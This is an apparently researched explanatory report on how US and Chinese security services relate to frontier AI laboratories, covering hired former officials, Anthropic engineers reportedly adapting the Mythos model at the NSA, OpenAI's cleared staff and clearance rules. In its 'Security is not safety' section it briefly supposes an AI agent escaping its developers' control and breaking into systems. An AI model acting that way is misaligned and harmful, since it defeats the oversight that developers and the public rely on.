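# Intelligence Agencies Inside Frontier AI Laboratories: Clearances, Secrecy and Safety Culture

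## What it means for security services to work inside an AI laboratory

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, in the Hindustan Times, names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as the principal ones. During 2025 and 2026, these private firms moved closer to the state's security services. Those are the agencies that gather foreign intelligence, hunt spies and guard government secrets. Former intelligence officers took jobs at the laboratories, laboratory engineers went to work at an agency, and government bodies tested new models, sometimes before their public release.

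Whether a state's security services make the work at a frontier laboratory safer, and what the laboratory and the public lose by having them there, depends a good deal on who comes inside. A retired CIA officer employed by OpenAI to guard its offices is different from a serving officer who tells CIA headquarters what the researchers are building.

### Secrets, and the people who keep them

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, without the company's filters or monitoring and without paying for the training.

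Other secrets are in people's heads or come up in meetings. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the Justice Department's account in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the recorder was in a USB port behind a television, covered with toilet paper. The charge is an allegation, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, did not attribute the case to a foreign state when he spoke about it.

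An insider threat is the danger of theft, leaking or sabotage by someone who already has legitimate access. An insider-threat programme vets and monitors an organisation's own staff. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason for AI companies to control employee access more tightly. Counterintelligence is the wider work of detecting and stopping spying, theft and sabotage by foreign states. The two overlap when a foreign service recruits an employee or plants one. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that it expects job applicants with false identities, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. But an insider-threat programme monitors all staff, including loyal employees who are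 unhappy with management.

Governments have their own, stricter system for controlling information. Information is classified when a government restricts its disclosure, by law or executive order, on national-security grounds. A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Under the "need to know" rule, the holder still sees only what their current task requires. Dividing information this way is called compartmentalization.

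In November 2026, a software fault shut much of the National Security Agency (NSA) workforce out of an internal classified network for days. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) cites one person as saying that many other NSA networks escaped because they were old and heavily "compartmented", meaning isolated from other systems. This separation limits the damage from a bad update or a spy, but people in one compartment may never learn what their colleagues in another know.

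Laboratories already practise a commercial form of secrecy. OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to Financial Times reporting that Constantin relays. A company's managers can lift this secrecy whenever they choose, but they cannot declassify government secrets, and an employee who discloses one risks prison as well as dismissal.

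Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice danger, report it and act on it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act, or to the public. Safety culture and whistleblowing both depend on information spreading beyond the people who first had it, and need-to-know rules exist to limit that spread.

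### The agencies

The US intelligence community is a group of 18 agencies and organisations. A few of them matter here, along with two civilian testing bodies.

- **NSA.** It collects signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and mounts cyberattacks on foreign adversaries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* describes; its director is also responsible for the security of classified and military networks.
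- **CIA.** The Central Intelligence Agency gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, analyses it and carries out covert operations.
- **FBI.** The Federal Bureau of Investigation handles counterintelligence inside the United States and leads federal investigations of computer intrusions.
- **Director of National Intelligence (DNI).** The director oversees the intelligence community, and in October 2026 the holder, Clayton, also took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported.
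- **CAISI, now CAISSI.** This Commerce Department centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of model capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
- **UK AI Security Institute.** This British government body tests frontier models and researches the risks they pose.

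CAISSI got its longer name from an order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department. The centre is civilian but has moved closer to the security side of government. Its duties include coordinating with the intelligence community on evaluation methods. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

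In June 2026 the White House gave the NSA much of the new work on frontier models and gave the Commerce Department rather little. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to run the evaluations. So the dispute over who should work inside the laboratories is partly between parts of the same government.

### Six arrangements that people confuse

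**Serving officers stationed in a company** are embedded in the full sense. They answer to one organisation but join in the daily work of another, with access close to that of its own staff. Section 3334 of *Title 50* of the US Code allows the head of an intelligence agency to lend an employee to a private organisation if the employee consents and all three parties agree in writing. Congress added artificial intelligence to the programme's named fields in December 2024.

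An NSA analyst lent to a laboratory for eighteen months would remain a federal employee on a regular NSA assignment and would owe the government at least eighteen months of further service afterwards. Postings initially last from three months to two years, with a limit of five years in total, and either side can end one at any time for any reason. The agreement must include a warning against using nonpublic government information, classified or not, for the laboratory's benefit, and an acknowledgement of the criminal law against federal employees' unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets. None of the required terms expressly stops the analyst from telling the NSA what goes on in the laboratory, so a company that wants such a restriction would have to negotiate it. The law permits these postings, but by late 2026 there was no confirmed case of a serving intelligence officer stationed permanently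 inside a US frontier laboratory.

Some AI companies hire former intelligence officials. The best-known example is Paul Nakasone, the retired general who once ran the NSA and now sits on OpenAI's board. These people work for the company, which pays them. They have a lasting duty to protect the classified information they learned in office, and they presumably keep their habits and friends from that time. That may give an agency influence, but not the authority to issue instructions.

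**Company staff stationed in an agency.** Anthropic has placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt its Mythos model, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. If such a posting falls under section 3334, the company keeps paying the engineer, but the law treats the engineer as an agency employee for purposes such as ethics and conflict-of-interest rules. Under that section, the engineer is not allowed to see trade secrets that would give the company a commercial advantage. Engineers can instead work under an ordinary supply contract, which sets its own terms. In either case, they may learn things about how their model is used that they cannot tell colleagues at the laboratory.

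**Company staff holding clearances.** Here, employees stay in their company jobs. An employee with a clearance can read a classified warning about, say, a foreign attempt to steal model weights, but cannot pass the details to a manager without one, because the government decides who may hear them.

**Agency test access.** Here, a government body examines a model without placing staff in the company. Under the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, issued on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The government's access is subject to nondisclosure and insider-risk terms, and the order rules out using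 the scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing. The NSA wants wide access, and its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

**Civilian embedded evaluators.** An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor, usually from a civilian organisation, who works inside a laboratory to examine its safety. Embedded evaluators may work closer to the research than any agency tester, but they have no state power. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. There is also no agreed standard for how much access is enough. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models asks for "appropriate access" but doesn't define the phrase. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises this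 gap.

| Arrangement | Who pays the person | To whom they report | What they may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officer in a company | The agency | The agency, on terms agreed with the company | No nonpublic government information for the company's benefit; no unauthorised disclosure of trade secrets |
| Former official hired by a company | The company | Company management | What company rules allow; never classified information from earlier service |
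| Company staff in an agency | The company | The agency for daily work; the company remains the employer | Classified information only to cleared people who need it |
| Company staff with clearances | The company | Company management, under government rules for classified work | Classified information only to cleared people who need it |
| Agency test access | The agency pays its own testers | The agency | Findings, within nondisclosure terms and classification rules |
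| Civilian embedded evaluator | Usually the evaluator's own organisation, whatever its funding | That organisation | What its agreement with the laboratory permits |

Some help from the agencies fits none of these rows. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs officials, including the NSA's director, to build partnerships with willing companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence, staging joint mock attacks on AI systems and helping to vet staff. An agency that helps to vet a laboratory's staff could gain some say over who works there, even without placing an officer in the building.

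### Security is not safety

Security means stopping people from stealing the model's weights, spying on meetings or sabotaging training runs. Safety means keeping the AI system itself from doing harm. A laboratory can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it can protect its weights from every foreign intelligence service while the model deceives its users, or build a well-behaved model and leave the weights on a poorly guarded server.

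The White House makes a similar distinction in the memorandum. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which means preventing outsiders from reading them, tampering with them or knocking them offline. It separately defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and "steerability" as the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. These last two are much closer to what safety researchers work on.

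AI safety and security depend on each other, so anyone who wants safe AI has reason to want decent security. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so a security failure can undo years of safety work. An AI agent that escapes its developers' control may also break into systems much as a human intruder would.

The methods of security and safety research are harder to reconcile. Security usually improves when fewer people have access to information, whereas safety research often benefits from wider access, because an outsider can repeat an experiment or an engineer from another team can recognise a fault. There are exceptions, since safety research does not benefit from wide circulation of a working recipe for defeating a model's safeguards. Still, an agency's skill at protecting secrets does not establish whether its presence would make the models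 safer.

Official language blurs the distinction between safety and security. RUSI observes that the organisations built to scrutinise AI have gradually moved from "safety" towards "security", and cites the renaming of the British institute and the new national-security mandate of the American centre. It describes the trend as securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that a smaller group may decide it without the usual debate and disclosure. Yet much of what these bodies test, such as whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, is safety in the sense used here, because it concerns the harm the system can do.

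"Controllable" raises a further difficulty, because it matters who controls the system. In the same memorandum, the White House told national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their personnel depend. This protects commanders from a supplier who cuts off access in wartime, but it also means that a laboratory that discovers a dangerous fault in a model already in military use could not shut the model down by itself.

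## Who works where: the arrangements known by late 2026

By late November 2026, there was no confirmed case of a serving intelligence officer stationed inside a US frontier laboratory. This is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for a board seat, because companies tend to announce their directors, while an agency would have good reasons to keep quiet about lending an officer. Most of the publicly known moves were by former officials who took company jobs and company staff who went to work for the government.

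### Serving officers, and two near misses

A plan reported in October 2026 comes close to the popular idea of spies in company jobs. Infobae's *El Pentágono busca crear un programa de espionaje encubierto* (2026), which carries a Washington Post story, describes a Pentagon effort to build up a corps of officers under "non-official cover". These officers pose as businesspeople or other private-sector staff, with no visible tie to the government. Half a dozen people familiar with the plan called it the covert side of a campaign of economic warfare against China and other competitors. Tom Rakusan, a 39-year CIA veteran, was overseeing the effort, which was still being planned. Congressional committees did not seem to have heard about it, and the Pentagon denied that it existed.

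Even according to the sources, the targets are foreign competitors, not American laboratories. But this kind of cover requires a plausible employer, and a company that agreed to provide it could hardly tell its staff. There is no evidence that anyone has asked an AI company to provide such cover.

Four technology executives are a harder case, because they became military officers without leaving the industry. In June 2025 the US Army set up Detachment 201, a unit of part-time advisers, and commissioned its first members as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve:

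- Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer
- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer
- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts
- Bob McGrew, once OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company

For a time, one of OpenAI's most senior managers also held a rank in the armed forces. He already worked at OpenAI when the Army recruited him, so the Army had not placed him there. The Wall Street Journal reported that the four would serve roughly 120 hours a year and stay off projects that could profit them or their employers. Their task was to advise the Army on adopting technology, which is not intelligence work, and there is no public evidence that any of them told the Army what his company was building. Whether all four still serve is unconfirmed.

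### Former officials in company posts

Much more is on record about people who have left government. Most of the names come from Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* and from the Financial Times investigation that Constantin relays. The Washington Times (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) add details. Everyone in the table moved from government to a company.

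| Person | Earlier government work | Place at the company | Last reported there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the NSA and of US Cyber Command | OpenAI's board, since June 2024 | November 2026 (Constantin) |
| Aristedes Mahairas | Nearly 24 years in the FBI | OpenAI's global head of corporate security, since August 2025 | November 2026 (Constantin) |
| Katrina Mulligan | Army, Justice Department, Office of the DNI, National Security Council | Leads OpenAI's government partnerships; joined in 2024 | July 2025 (Hindustan Times) |
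| Tarun Chhabra | Led technology policy at the National Security Council | Anthropic's head of national-security policy | July 2025 (Hindustan Times) |
| David Cohen | CIA deputy director, twice | Anthropic's national security advisory council | November 2026 (Constantin) |
| Dave Luber | NSA cybersecurity director | Anthropic's national security advisory council | November 2026 (The Straits Times) |
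| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body | Anthropic; post not stated | May 2026 (Insurance Journal) |

Of these seven, Nakasone has the most formal authority. He sits on OpenAI's board and on its safety and security committee, which OpenAI said in September 2024 could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That gives a former head of the NSA a say in whether OpenAI releases its models, which is more than any NSA tester has under the voluntary scheme. The Washington Times called him a facilitator of collaboration between spies and AI makers, but nothing public shows that he has passed OpenAI's information to the NSA or taken requests from it.

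Mahairas has a narrower job, protecting the company's people, premises and secrets. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, citing a person familiar with the company's plans. The recruits' names, number and duties are not public.

Mulligan and Chhabra, by contrast, deal with government as a customer. In June 2025 Mulligan told a Washington conference that she was working on projects with the national laboratories, the Defense Department, the intelligence community and the defence industry. She gave few details of the intelligence work, but said OpenAI had to "partner with government" to develop AI safely. Officials like her can affect what a laboratory builds by explaining what the agencies would buy, without any secret channel to their old colleagues. One such product is Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for government users. The public version of Claude may refuse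 documents with classified markings, and Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude Gov to accept them.

Anthropic's council, launched in August 2025, also includes Roy Blunt, a former senator. Its role is advisory, and it is not publicly known how much of the company's unreleased work its members see. Cohen's membership also raises a question about conflicts of interest. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the United States was expanding its spying on Chinese companies in fields including AI. Cohen, his predecessor, argued in Foreign Affairs that the intelligence agencies should go further, according to Infobae. Anthropic competes with some of the Chinese companies that such spying would target. There is no sign that Cohen wrote on Anthropic's behalf, and he may well have held the view for years, but a reader of the article would want to know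 about both his CIA past and his role at Anthropic.

Kelly's entry in the table shows why counts of "former national-security officials" at the laboratories need care. Such a count could easily include people like her, who came from the civilian side of government and brought different habits. Her institute wrote tests and voluntary safety standards under President Biden, and it became the Commerce Department's present testing centre.

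### The people who watch the staff

Ordinary employees are more likely to meet security recruits whom the press has not named. Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own workforce. The company told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. This statement confirms the programme in general terms, but not how many former intelligence officers work in it or what they can read.

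Amar Ujala's *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring. They show that Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. These are an outside firm's figures, and they do not show how many of the recruits came from an intelligence agency. Anthropic was also growing fast, and companies growing at that speed hire more people in almost every profession.

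In November 2026 OpenAI advertised for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic advertised for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. Most counterintelligence posts at the AI firms pay between $200,000 and $500,000, according to The Straits Times, and a recruiter told Reuters that the top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. Agencies cannot match these salaries, and the pay alone would explain much of the movement from government to the laboratories, even if the agencies had no plan to place people there.

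The practice is not limited to AI companies or to the United States. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print computer chips, hired a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence in 2024. It has an "Intelligence Fusion Centre" and has advertised for an intelligence officer in Taiwan. Companies with valuable secrets have long hired people with this kind of experience. The frontier laboratories started doing so later, and Revelio described counterintelligence hiring as new for them.

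Former spies in these jobs have less power than their old titles suggest. The recruiter, Kathy Lavinder, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" because executives do as they please. She was talking about executives' private lives, but the same is true of decisions about research. If a security chief wants to restrict access to a project and the head of research wants more people on it, the company's management decides.

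Staff do hear from the security teams, however. Mint's reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, describes OpenAI's training sessions. In one scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground, starts asking about work and turns out to be a spy. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens when working on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. Some sessions cover "honey pots", agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

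Most of these details come from people familiar with the sessions. OpenAI was already using the playground scenario before the arrest of the engineer accused of hiding a recorder. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Much of the advice is ordinary caution. Its effect on how freely colleagues talk is harder to judge, and the article contains no evidence about it.

### Divided offices

OpenAI had begun to close off its work before Mahairas arrived. El Español's *La paranoia de OpenAI crece mientras le roban ingenieros y amenazan espías* (2025), drawing on an earlier Financial Times report, dates the tighter rules to the summer of 2024 at the latest. The measures worked at several levels:

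- **Projects.** While OpenAI was developing o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, team members had to check that a colleague had approval before they discussed it in shared office space.
- **Computers.** The company kept its most important technology on isolated systems. By default these blocked every attempt to connect to the internet unless someone explicitly authorised it.
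- **Rooms.** Fingerprint scanners controlled entry to the most sensitive areas.

By November 2026 the tented spaces and turnstiles were also in place, and private and public meeting rooms were in separate areas, each with its own access rules, according to the Financial Times. Meta went further and kept other employees out of the entire building that housed its Superintelligence Lab in Menlo Park, California.

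The o1 rule closely resembles "need to know", but for most of the named recruits, the dates do not support the idea that former intelligence officers brought it with them. Mahairas joined about a year after the tightening began. Nakasone arrived in June 2024, around the time it started, which does not establish that he proposed it. Commercial rivalry alone can lead a laboratory to compartmentalize, and El Español describes motives of this kind. It reports that the controls became more important after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models and OpenAI accused it of copying, and that OpenAI was also worried about Meta, which was offering OpenAI's engineers enormous sums to leave.

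Both Financial Times reports relied at least partly on unnamed insiders. OpenAI did not publish its access rules, but it told the newspaper in 2026 that it protected its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The clearest case of laboratory staff working inside an intelligence agency is Anthropic's half-dozen engineers at the NSA, but the evidence for it is a single Financial Times story from early June 2026. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) attributes the story to people familiar with the arrangement. TechSpot and The Decoder retell the same story and add no independent source. Anthropic did not comment.

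The engineers are "forward-deployed", a software-industry term for staff who work on a customer's premises and tailor the product to their needs. They adapt Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, and guide the agency's use of it.

Agencies have clear reasons to want a company's engineers on site. In 2025 many intelligence agencies were building their own software around the laboratories' chatbots, and Hindustan Times found that this often left them far behind the models that the public could use. The agencies' models also typically run on secure servers with no link to the public internet. A company's engineers can normally monitor and fix a product from their own desks, but on such a network somebody presumably has to do this in person.

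Much less is known about what the engineers do day to day. According to headlines, the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations, but TechSpot notes that it was unclear whether the model was being used in active campaigns or whether Anthropic's staff were helping with live hacking. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. These statements can all be true, because offensive work includes a long preparation stage of looking for flaws in the software a target uses and building tools to exploit them.

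An Anthropic engineer who improves the model's search for flaws is doing roughly what a supplier's engineer does anywhere, but one who helps break into a particular foreign network is taking part in an intelligence operation.

Anthropic's work with both the NSA and software defenders could create conflicts even without live operations. The company presents Mythos as a defensive tool, and partner companies in its Project Glasswing use the model to find software flaws so they can be fixed. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Suppose an engineer at the NSA learns of a flaw that the agency wants to keep open for its own use. Colleagues on the defensive project would want to fix it, but the engineer could not tell them about it. No report suggests that this has happened.

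The engineers' clearance levels are not public, and neither is the legal basis for their presence, which could be section 3334 of Title 50 or an ordinary supply contract. It is also unclear whether the posting continues. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, although The Decoder reports that the Pentagon's ban on the company exempted its work for the NSA. Later in June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further restriction, and it is not known whether the engineers stayed after that.

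### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI has said more about its cleared employees, though not how many it has. It already had some before its best-known military agreement. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, said it would use OpenAI's models for national-security research, and OpenAI said that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety there.

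In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It said that cleared, forward-deployed engineers would help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would remain "in the loop". (Alignment research tries to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend.) OpenAI presented the clearances as a safeguard. Without them, none of its safety staff could see how the models behaved on those networks.

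That argument has some force, because only safety researchers with clearances can look at the classified work at all. But the value of their access depends on what they may do with what they find, and OpenAI has not published a procedure for a cleared employee who finds a use that breaks the agreement. It is also unclear how much of the classified work these researchers see, since "in the loop" could mean daily access to records of the model's use or an occasional meeting.

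Current and former employees publicly criticized the agreement, and OpenAI amended it within days. Palazzolo reported in The Information in March 2026 that the new text barred using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon had affirmed that its own intelligence agencies, "for example, the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. He said serving them would require a further change to the contract.

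On that account, OpenAI's cleared engineers were to work with the military but stay out of the NSA, while Anthropic's engineers were reportedly inside the NSA three months later. The exclusion covered only agencies that belong to the Pentagon, so it did not apply to the CIA. It also concerned only the use of OpenAI's services, so it did not settle whether the NSA could test OpenAI's models. According to DiMolfetta, the agency hoped to test every developer's models by August.

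Poulson's newsletter article *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that OpenAI had a smaller contract, worth $3.5 million, to give US Cyber Command "AI platform training". The contract was active when OpenAI made its statement about the NSA. Cyber Command conducts the military's cyberattacks. Nakasone led it and the NSA at the same time before he joined OpenAI's board.

The contract does not strictly contradict Altman's statement, since Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency. But anyone who took the statement to mean that OpenAI kept away from the government's hackers would have been wrong. Poulson does not show that Nakasone was involved in the contract. His evidence comes from a federal procurement database. He treats the contract as genuine, but he also reports that a security researcher had managed to insert fake OpenAI awards into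 the database. There is no public information on what the trainers could see or whether they held clearances.

The $3.5 million was about 75 per cent more than the $2 million the government had so far committed under OpenAI's separate 2025 Pentagon contract, which news reports had valued at up to $200 million. A contract's ceiling therefore gives a poor idea of how many company employees are working inside the government.

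By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed further AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA carried over into its later deal.

### China

China announced a much more direct arrangement in August 2015. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police, said it would set up "network security offices" inside important websites and internet companies so that police could act early against online crime. Officers would be fully embedded, working on company premises while answering to the ministry. There is no confirmed American equivalent.

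The comparison needs some care because the plan dealt with internet platforms and their users' behaviour, years before companies trained large language models. Its officers were also police, not foreign-intelligence staff, although the ministry has a role in domestic political security, so the line between police and intelligence work is less clear there than at the FBI. How many of the offices still operate is unconfirmed, as is whether any of them covers the AI teams at a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

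Chinese controls on AI staff have also extended to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might give away confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. This was guidance rather than a formal ban, but those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met.

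The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that the company's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding passports. If so, the employer was enforcing a restriction that served the state, and the state did not need an officer on site to enforce it. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither established how many people the limits covered. Whether the limits still apply in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

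## What a security clearance does to a laboratory and its staff

Before an OpenAI engineer can open a classified file, the government has to approve both the engineer and the company. Most of the rules for companies are in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to any business or university that an agency clears to receive classified information, including AI laboratories and shipyards.

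### One researcher's path to a clearance

A US citizen who works as a researcher at a laboratory with a classified contract cannot apply for a clearance herself. Her employer has to sponsor her by deciding that she needs classified information to carry out the contract and then sending the government a request. The manual limits these requests to the smallest number of people who can do the work efficiently, and it forbids companies to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A laboratory that wanted to clear its whole safety team now, in case a classified project needed them later, would have trouble justifying that under the rule.

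She then fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, drug use, mental health and any arrests. The company's facility security officer, who runs its security for classified work, checks that the answers are complete but may not share them within the company. The government has begun to replace the form with a simpler one. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports just over 300 of the new forms in the spring quarter of 2026, so most applicants still fill in the old one.

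Investigators check what she wrote against official records and interview people when necessary. Most investigators work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which is part of the Pentagon. Some agencies also require a polygraph test.

An official called an adjudicator then judges the file under 13 guidelines, which cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The adjudicator considers how serious and recent a problem is, and resolves doubts in favour of national security.

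The clearance standards on foreign influence and drug use probably cause more trouble at an AI laboratory than at most contractors. A researcher with parents in China has to persuade the adjudicator that nobody could use them to pressure her. LawAI, a legal research group, warns in a report on hiring AI experts during a crisis that the drug standards may disqualify or discourage people from Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

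Approval alone does not give an employee access to classified information. She must also have a need to know the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, in front of a witness. The agreement is with the United States, so it still binds her if she resigns from the laboratory, and the laboratory's chief executive cannot waive it. If she refuses to sign, the laboratory must deny her access to classified information and report the refusal.

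A cleared employee's duty of secrecy continues even after a leak. Classified information stays classified when a newspaper prints it, and her employer must go on protecting it. If an employee downloads the leaked material, the company has to notify the government.

### Vetting, reporting and publishing

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. It now runs automated checks on their records all the time, which it calls continuous vetting. The DCSA retired the old reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Contractor staff account for roughly 984,000 enrolments in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. ANew record, such as an arrest, can produce an alert that an official must resolve. Contractors complained to the DCSA that they had no reliable timeline for resolving alerts, and that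 an open alert can block an employee's move to a new project while she continues on her current one.

A separate directive requires clearance holders like her to report their private foreign travel, normally before they leave, and any close or continuing relationships with foreign citizens. Casual contact doesn't count, so she would not have to report every foreign colleague who sits near her, but a close friendship with one of them could well qualify.

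Her employer has its own duty to tell the government about "adverse information" concerning any cleared employee, meaning anything beyond rumour that reflects badly on her integrity or suggests that she may not protect secrets. The duty applies even after she leaves the company, and courts have shielded employers from defamation claims over reports that the rules require. Managers of cleared staff therefore sometimes cannot keep an employee's troubles private, as managers at an ordinary technology company could.

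The clearance may affect her career most when she wants to publish. Under Standard Form 312, if she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorised official before disclosing it. People with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, sign a stricter agreement. It requires them, for life, to submit any writing that touches on that information, or on the activities behind it, for government prepublication review before they show it to a publisher. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond.

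A researcher with a clearance would not have to submit a paper on image recognition for government review if it was unrelated to her classified work. She would probably have to submit a paper on how models find software flaws if she had watched the NSA use a model for that purpose. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified.

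### How long it takes

The average clearance time for contractor staff is the best guide to how long a laboratory's staff will wait. In the latest figures, which the DCSA official Tom Giancoli presented to the government's advisory committee on contractor security, the average is 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret. Adjudication is the slowest stage of an average Top Secret case, taking 126 days, compared with 97 for the investigation and 20 for paperwork.

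Official government-wide figures look far better, as the table shows, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that they also include a very large number of military recruits.

| Measure (days from start to decision) | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor staff, all cases, latest average | 243 | 197 |
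| Contractor staff, fastest 90%, October–December 2025 | 227 | 156 |
| Whole government, fastest 90%, January–March 2026 | 148 | 85 |
| Whole-government target | 75 | 40 |

The late-2025 contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026). The DCSA has since changed its method, so the first two rows do not show whether the wait has lengthened, or by how much. GAO, Congress's audit office, has found the government's timeliness data too unreliable for proper oversight, so there is little reason to trust any of these numbers to the day.

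If nothing adverse has turned up, the government may grant an applicant temporary eligibility while the investigation continues, normally for no more than a year. An applicant who loses temporary eligibility cannot appeal. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates from incomplete data that about 80 per cent of people under vetting can begin work on a preliminary decision, though this does not necessarily mean they can see classified files.

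The quickest way for a laboratory to get cleared staff is to hire people who already have clearances, because agencies are supposed to accept one another's decisions. Transferring a clearance within the Pentagon took about two days in the spring of 2026. This gives laboratories a reason to recruit former officials, in addition to their expertise and contacts.

### What the company takes on

A company needs its own approval, known as a facility clearance, before any employee can see classified information on its contracts. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own. The company must also be organised under US law and located in the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so an American part of Google would have to hold the clearance.

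Under the eCFR manual, the senior manager responsible for the cleared business, the facility security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme all need clearances and, except in unusual cases, must be US citizens. Other directors and executives with influence over the classified work must either get clearances or be formally excluded by the board. The board must affirm in its resolution that the excluded person cannot adversely affect how the company carries out classified contracts.

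Excluding senior staff from classified information could cause problems for safety. Suppose a laboratory's board excludes its head of safety because she is a Canadian citizen. She cannot see how an agency uses the model, and the board has certified that her position does not allow her to damage the company's performance of the contract. It is hard to see how she could then insist on suspending the model on that agency's network.

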